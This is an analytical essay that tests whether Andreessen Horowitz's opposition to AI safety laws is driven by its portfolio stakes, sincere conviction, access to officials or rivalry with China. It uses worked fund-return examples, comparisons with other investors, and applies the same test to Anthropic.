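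Andreessen also has a stake in one of the giants, Meta. According to VectorShift, he has been a Meta director since 2008 and also sits on Coinbase's board. Mann (2026) still listed him among Meta's directors in January 2026. FinancialReports' *Meta Platforms, Inc. Director's Dealing 2025* (2025), a copy of a securities filing, shows two indirect holdings totalling 261,304 Meta shares, worth around $200 million at the time. Techdirt calls Meta "the most anti-little tech company around", but Meta and the start-ups wanted the same thing on open weights, because Meta was publishing its models.

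### How a rule reaches a fund's returns

Compliance is the most obvious cost, but it matters least to a fund's most successful companies. If buyers value a company at 20 times its yearly profit, a safety law that costs it $2 million a year lowers its value by $40 million. That is 40% of the value of a $100 million company, but only 0.4% of the value of a $10 billion one. Since a few very large successes produce most of a fund's returns, compliance costs can hurt the fund badly only if they cause a company to fail before it becomes one of those successes.

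Liability works differently, because shareholders can't lose more than they put in. If a court orders a start-up worth $500 million to pay $10 billion to the victims of a disaster, the start-up goes bankrupt and the victims bear most of the loss. Its investors therefore have less reason to fear an enormous claim than a medium-sized one. A large company that might buy the start-up has much more reason to worry, because it could pay the claim, so liability also lowers the price investors can get for their shares.

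The firm has itself described this effect on investors. In comments sent to the US Copyright Office on 30 October 2023, a16z (2023) wrote that investors had put in "billions and billions of dollars" on the understanding that developers may train models on copyrighted work without paying, and that changing the rule would "jeopardize future investment". It estimated that royalties could cost AI developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and said only the largest companies could afford them. There is some support for the claim about large companies. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated copies of their books and continued operating as before, which few start-ups could have done.

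A delayed release costs money even if nothing else goes wrong. For an investor who expects a 20% annual return, a three-month delay reduces the present value of a sale by about 4.5%. The loss is greater if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime. During the June 2026 controls, Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, predicted that they would "start seriously impacting companies' bottom lines", according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

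Limits on open weights would hurt some of the companies a16z has invested in and help others. Mistral, a French developer in which a16z led a large investment in December 2023, publishes the weights of many of its models. OpenAI, another a16z investment, sells access to its best models and would gain if free alternatives disappeared.

All of these costs eventually lower the price a fund gets when it sells its stake in a start-up. Sales also affect how much venture firms can raise. Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026) reports that American firms raised almost $223 billion for new funds in 2022 but only $66.1 billion in 2025, mainly because too few start-ups had been going public or finding buyers, and outside investors wanted their old money back first. A safety law can make buyers harder to find even if it exempts start-ups, because a start-up may lose its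 exemption when a large company buys it.

### Would a $25 million gift pay for itself?

A hypothetical $1 billion fund holds a $2.5 billion stake in one AI company and $1 billion in other assets. Its partners take 20% of the profit.

1. The fund is worth $3.5 billion, so its profit is $2.5 billion and the partners' share is $500 million.
2. A new rule cuts the value of the AI stake by a fifth, or $500 million. The profit falls to $2 billion and the partners' share to $400 million.
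3. The rule has cost the partners $100 million and the fund's outside investors $400 million.
4. If the partners give $25 million to a super PAC, they break even when the gift lowers the chance of the rule by 25 ÷ 100, or 25 percentage points, for example from 60% to 35%.

Few single gifts could be expected to do that. But a16z has much larger stakes than this imaginary fund. Its third fund started with $1 billion in 2012, and by September 2025 it was worth 11.3 times what its investors had paid in, after fees. The fund was an early investor in Coinbase and Databricks, and Databricks has since reached a value of $134 billion. In the longer version of his profile, Not Boring's *a16z*, McCormick supposes for the sake of argument that a16z still owns about 15% of Databricks, a stake that would be worth roughly $20 billion.

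| Stake | Effect of the rule | Partners' loss | Cut in the rule's chance that justifies $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | Value falls 20% | $100 million | 25 points |
| $2.5 billion | Value falls 2% | $10 million | None is enough |
| $20 billion | Value falls 20% | $800 million | About 3 points |
| $20 billion | Value falls 2% | $80 million | About 31 points |

Whether the gift makes financial sense depends almost entirely on how much the rule would reduce the value of the firm's stake. If a rule would take a fifth off a $20 billion stake, the gift is a bargain. The laws that California and New York passed seem likely to take off about 2% or less. Databricks spent around $10 million training its best-known open-weight model in 2024, a tenth of SB 1047's cost threshold, so even that bill wouldn't have covered it. A purely financial case for the gift therefore requires either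 fear of much stricter laws later or a rule that would hurt many of the firm's companies at once.

The table also makes the gift look like a better investment than it is, because it treats the partners as one person. Andreessen and Horowitz share the firm's profits with their other partners, pay tax on what they get, and can't deduct political gifts from their taxable income. Competing venture firms would benefit from the gift without paying anything.

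Economists have asked for decades why companies don't give far more to politics if donations reliably buy policy at prices like these. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress, and roughly three-quarters of the results showed no clear effect in the expected direction. They concluded that most donors give because they like taking part in politics. Super PACs didn't exist then, and $25 million is a lot to spend for that reason alone. Still, a donor who enjoys politics and also has money at stake could have reason to give even if the expected financial return is smaller than the gift.

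### Four explanations and what they predict

The investors' position may be explained by their financial stakes, or they may sincerely believe what they say and would believe it without the investments. They may also be reacting to how officials treated them, or care most about beating China. Each explanation leads to different expectations about their behavior.

| Explanation | Investors with similar stakes should... | On rules for only the largest developers, a16z should... | If Trump restricts models, a16z should... |
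|---|---|---|---|
| Money | take similar positions | oppose them if it owns such developers | protest when its own companies suffer |
| Conviction | divide by belief | accept them if it mainly wants fairness for start-ups, and oppose them if it wants AI development left free | protest as loudly as under Biden |
| Grievance and access | divide by how officials treated them | oppose them when unfriendly officials propose them | stay fairly quiet |
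| Rivalry with China | divide by how they see China | oppose them if they slow America's best companies | protest if American companies lose ground |

### Similar stakes, different sides

Hoffman is the closest thing to a controlled comparison with Andreessen because their financial stakes were similar. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board and Andreessen on Meta's, while each backed AI start-ups that competed with the company he served. A December 2023 Fortune headline paired them for this reason. But Inflection AI, a start-up Hoffman co-founded, was one of the seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments to Biden's White House, and Hoffman later supported Harris.

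Khosla's views fit his investments better, because keeping the most powerful models unpublished would protect OpenAI from free competitors. But a16z reportedly bought OpenAI shares too, in the spring of 2023, and took the opposite view. Money could still explain some of the difference, because OpenAI was one of Khosla's biggest successes and only one of many holdings for a16z.

Khosla also opposed SB 1047, which threatened developers with penalties, so the two men agreed about that bill. Financial interest seems to predict investors' views of a specific, costly law better than it predicts their choice of president or how much they worry about AI.

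The grievance explanation does not easily account for Chris Larsen, co-founder of the crypto company Ripple. The SEC sued him personally in 2020 and continued the case under Gensler until 2023, so he had more cause for resentment than Andreessen did. But he backs You Can Push Back, which *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists as an ally of Public First, the network that supports AI safety laws. Gage also reports that OpenAI employees helped fund Dream NYC, another ally, while OpenAI's president was financing the other side. People who own shares in the same company evidently disagree about whether it needs regulating.

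### Which came first, the views or the investments?

In 2014 Andreessen published an essay arguing that robots wouldn't take all the jobs, a claim he repeated almost unchanged in 2023. By then his firm, a16z, had several AI stakes, including one in the chatbot company Character.AI, whose $150 million funding round it led that March. His general defense of technology therefore came before these investments. But a16z had already invested in Databricks and Coinbase in 2013, and Andreessen has made his living from new technology since the 1990s, so he has had money at stake for as long as he has held these views.

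The firm's lobbying started with crypto. In October 2022 it hired Collin McCune to explain crypto to politicians, according to Not Boring, and he only later took on AI and everything else. Crypto was also where the firm's profits were most at risk. Its first crypto fund had returned 5.4 times investors' money in cash by late 2025. The SEC sued Coinbase on 6 June 2023, the same day Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*. The timing was a coincidence, since he must have written most of the essay earlier, but he was already in a fight with federal regulators when he turned to AI.

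McCormick is unusually frank about the financial motive, writing that for a16z to return its funds, "staying out of politics is no longer an ...". He also insists that the founders believe every word of their start-up agenda, and he sees no conflict between the two claims. Horowitz also combines financial motive with conviction in his fundraising announcement, writing that America will probably lose its technological lead if the firm fails to "push the policies of the country in the right direction".

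Psychologists and economists have good evidence that money can bias sincere people. In an experiment published in 1995 by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of people read the same testimony and tried to settle a lawsuit over a road accident, with one playing the injured man and the other the man he was suing. Both could earn a bonus by correctly guessing what a real judge had awarded. When the pairs learned their roles before reading the testimony, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. Knowing their side had changed how they read the evidence, even though they could earn more by guessing accurately. Like the pairs who learned their roles first, Andreessen has always known his side before reading the evidence about a technology rule.

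But some people dislike regulation before they have a financial reason to. The Stanford computer science students in Broockman and colleagues' survey mostly shared the founders' politics, though they had no companies to protect. People with these views are probably more likely than others to become founders and investors, so the views may lead to the financial stakes as well as result from them.

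### Rules that only large companies have to follow

Fair treatment for start-ups does not seem to have been a16z's main concern. The firm objected to SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from most of its requirements, and Leading the Future campaigned against the legislator who wrote New York's similar law.

"Little Tech" is also a loose description of what the firm owns. The firm managed over $22 billion in growth funds by January 2026, according to *Alex Immerman* (George, 2026), and its largest holding brings in more than $4.8 billion a year. OpenAI and xAI are among the few companies that California's law was written for. The firm's opposition to these laws therefore fits both a financial motive and a belief that governments should leave AI development alone. It doesn't fit a concern only for small companies, unless the firm expects lawmakers to lower the thresholds later.

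The copyright filing fits the start-up argument better, because royalties would burden small developers most. But royalties would also cost OpenAI and Meta a lot of money, so a16z's opposition to them doesn't show whether it cares about small companies or large ones.

Andreessen's attack on licensing is more revealing, because his firm owned OpenAI shares that would have gained value from the protected cartel he warned about. His opposition is therefore evidence of conviction, but only slight evidence, because the start-ups a cartel would shut out made up far more of the firm's business.

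The firm doesn't oppose all regulation. It helped get the 2025 stablecoin law passed, which placed part of the crypto industry under federal rules for the first time. Clear rules made stablecoins more respectable and so more valuable. The firm's support for the law is therefore consistent with a financial motive, although Horowitz had already asked for such rules in 2023.

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists in AI policy about how companies influence regulation. Fifteen of them mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The specialists mainly feared that this influence would lead to weak rules or none, the opposite of what Andreessen's story about bootleggers predicts. The interviews record opinions, though, and don't measure influence.

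### When Trump restricted AI models

Andreessen once warned that Biden's approach to AI would bring "tyranny far beyond anything even imagined by the Communists and Fascists", as quoted in Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026). When Trump's officials went further than Biden had and forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Andreessen responded with satire. This is the best evidence for the access explanation, because someone who opposed government control of AI purely on principle would have been at least as angry in 2026 as in 2024.

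Money can explain the mild reaction too. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and xAI, so a16z's companies might even have gained from the ban. But two weeks later the White House limited the release of OpenAI's next model, which hurt one of a16z's holdings, and the reaction was still nothing like the 2024 campaign. Andreessen may have complained privately, since he sat on Trump's council of science advisers, or he may have feared retaliation against his companies, as others in the industry did.

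In Techdirt, Masnick supports the access explanation with passages from the founders' July 2024 podcast. Horowitz says there that Ivanka Trump and her children had just visited his house and that they all went to see the magician David Copperfield. Masnick also suggests that Trump rewrote part of his platform after dining with the two men. This is doubtful for AI policy, because Trump had already promised to cancel Biden's order, and Andreessen said only that the dinner "confirmed" it.

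Access and policy are hard to separate as motives because investors use access to influence policy, as Sacks did when he called Trump about AI testing in May 2026. Even an investor who cared only about policy would want access to the president.

Rivalry with China explains less than the other three. Someone who cared about it above all would want to keep advanced chips and the best models' weights out of China, but Sacks favoured fewer limits on chip exports and a16z defends open weights. They reply that the world should run on American technology, a position that also suits their investments. a16z has used the rivalry as an argument in very different disputes too. In its copyright filing, it argued that a stricter reading of copyright law could make America lose "the battle for global AI dominance". Because the firm uses the rivalry to support whatever it already wants, the rivalry doesn't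 explain why it wants those things. Tension with China is also good for Anduril's business, so even a sincere fear of China would fit with a16z's interest in its defence holdings.

### The same test for Anthropic

People who want AI regulation have financial stakes too. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit, according to Gage, which is not much less than Andreessen and Horowitz gave to the other side. Rules that burden smaller developers or restrict open weights would protect Anthropic's business. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models, which OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic, which has never released such a model, did not sign, as Masnick (2026) pointed out in *frontier models*. Either financial self-interest or sincere concern about safety would lead a company to make that choice.

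The order of events gives less reason to suspect a financial motive at Anthropic than at a16z. Dario Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on preventing AI accidents in 2016, five years before he co-founded the company. He worked at Google then and had no start-up that regulation might protect. But like Andreessen, he has since spent years weighing evidence about AI rules while having a large financial stake in them.

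Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence of its motives. The company had been publishing the kind of safety plan the law requires since September 2023, so it gave up almost nothing while its competitors faced new duties. On SB 1047, which would have burdened it more, it asked for weaker pre-harm enforcement and then gave only cautious support. A self-interested company would have taken both positions, but one that believed in regulation might well have done the same.

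Anthropic's demand that the government be able to block unsafe models is better evidence of conviction. The government could use that power against Anthropic as easily as against any other company, and in June 2026 officials did use a cruder version of it. A company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would have proposed a policy that was less risky for itself.

Anthropic's investors don't act as a group. Amazon and Google own large stakes in the company, but Google opposed SB 1047, and Amazon's chief executive gave the government the warning that led to Fable's withdrawal, which hurt Amazon's own investment. Founders Fund bought into Anthropic in February 2026, though Peter Thiel, one of its partners, has long attacked people who want to slow technology down. Jaan Tallinn had already spent about a decade funding research into the dangers of AI when he led Anthropic's first big funding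 round in 2021. Owning part of Anthropic doesn't by itself make investors want regulation, since Google and Founders Fund are not campaigning for it.

### What the evidence cannot separate

Andreessen's beliefs guide his investments, which in turn give him good reason to keep those beliefs. His financial interests and his convictions would therefore lead him to the same position on almost every rule he has faced, so more examples of him opposing regulation won't help show which one explains his opposition. The licensing dispute is one of the few cases where the two would lead him to even slightly different positions.

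Outsiders also can't work out how much a given bill would cost a16z, because American law doesn't require a venture firm to publish what each of its private stakes is worth. The critics' best-known survey of its portfolio, *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), doesn't provide enough information to estimate this. It covers 18 investments that Johnston considers among the firm's most notorious, including AI companion apps, gambling sites and a platform hosting deepfake models. He chose them for being bad, so they aren't typical, and they have little to do with frontier models. Most would be affected by laws against harmful uses of AI, which a16z says it accepts. Its reaction to tough enforcement against its own companies would be a fair test of whether it means it.

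A change of president would better test the access explanation. If a Democratic president imposed the June 2026 controls again, on the same companies and for the same reasons, and Andreessen responded with another campaign instead of a joke, it would be hard to explain the difference by his principles or his investments.
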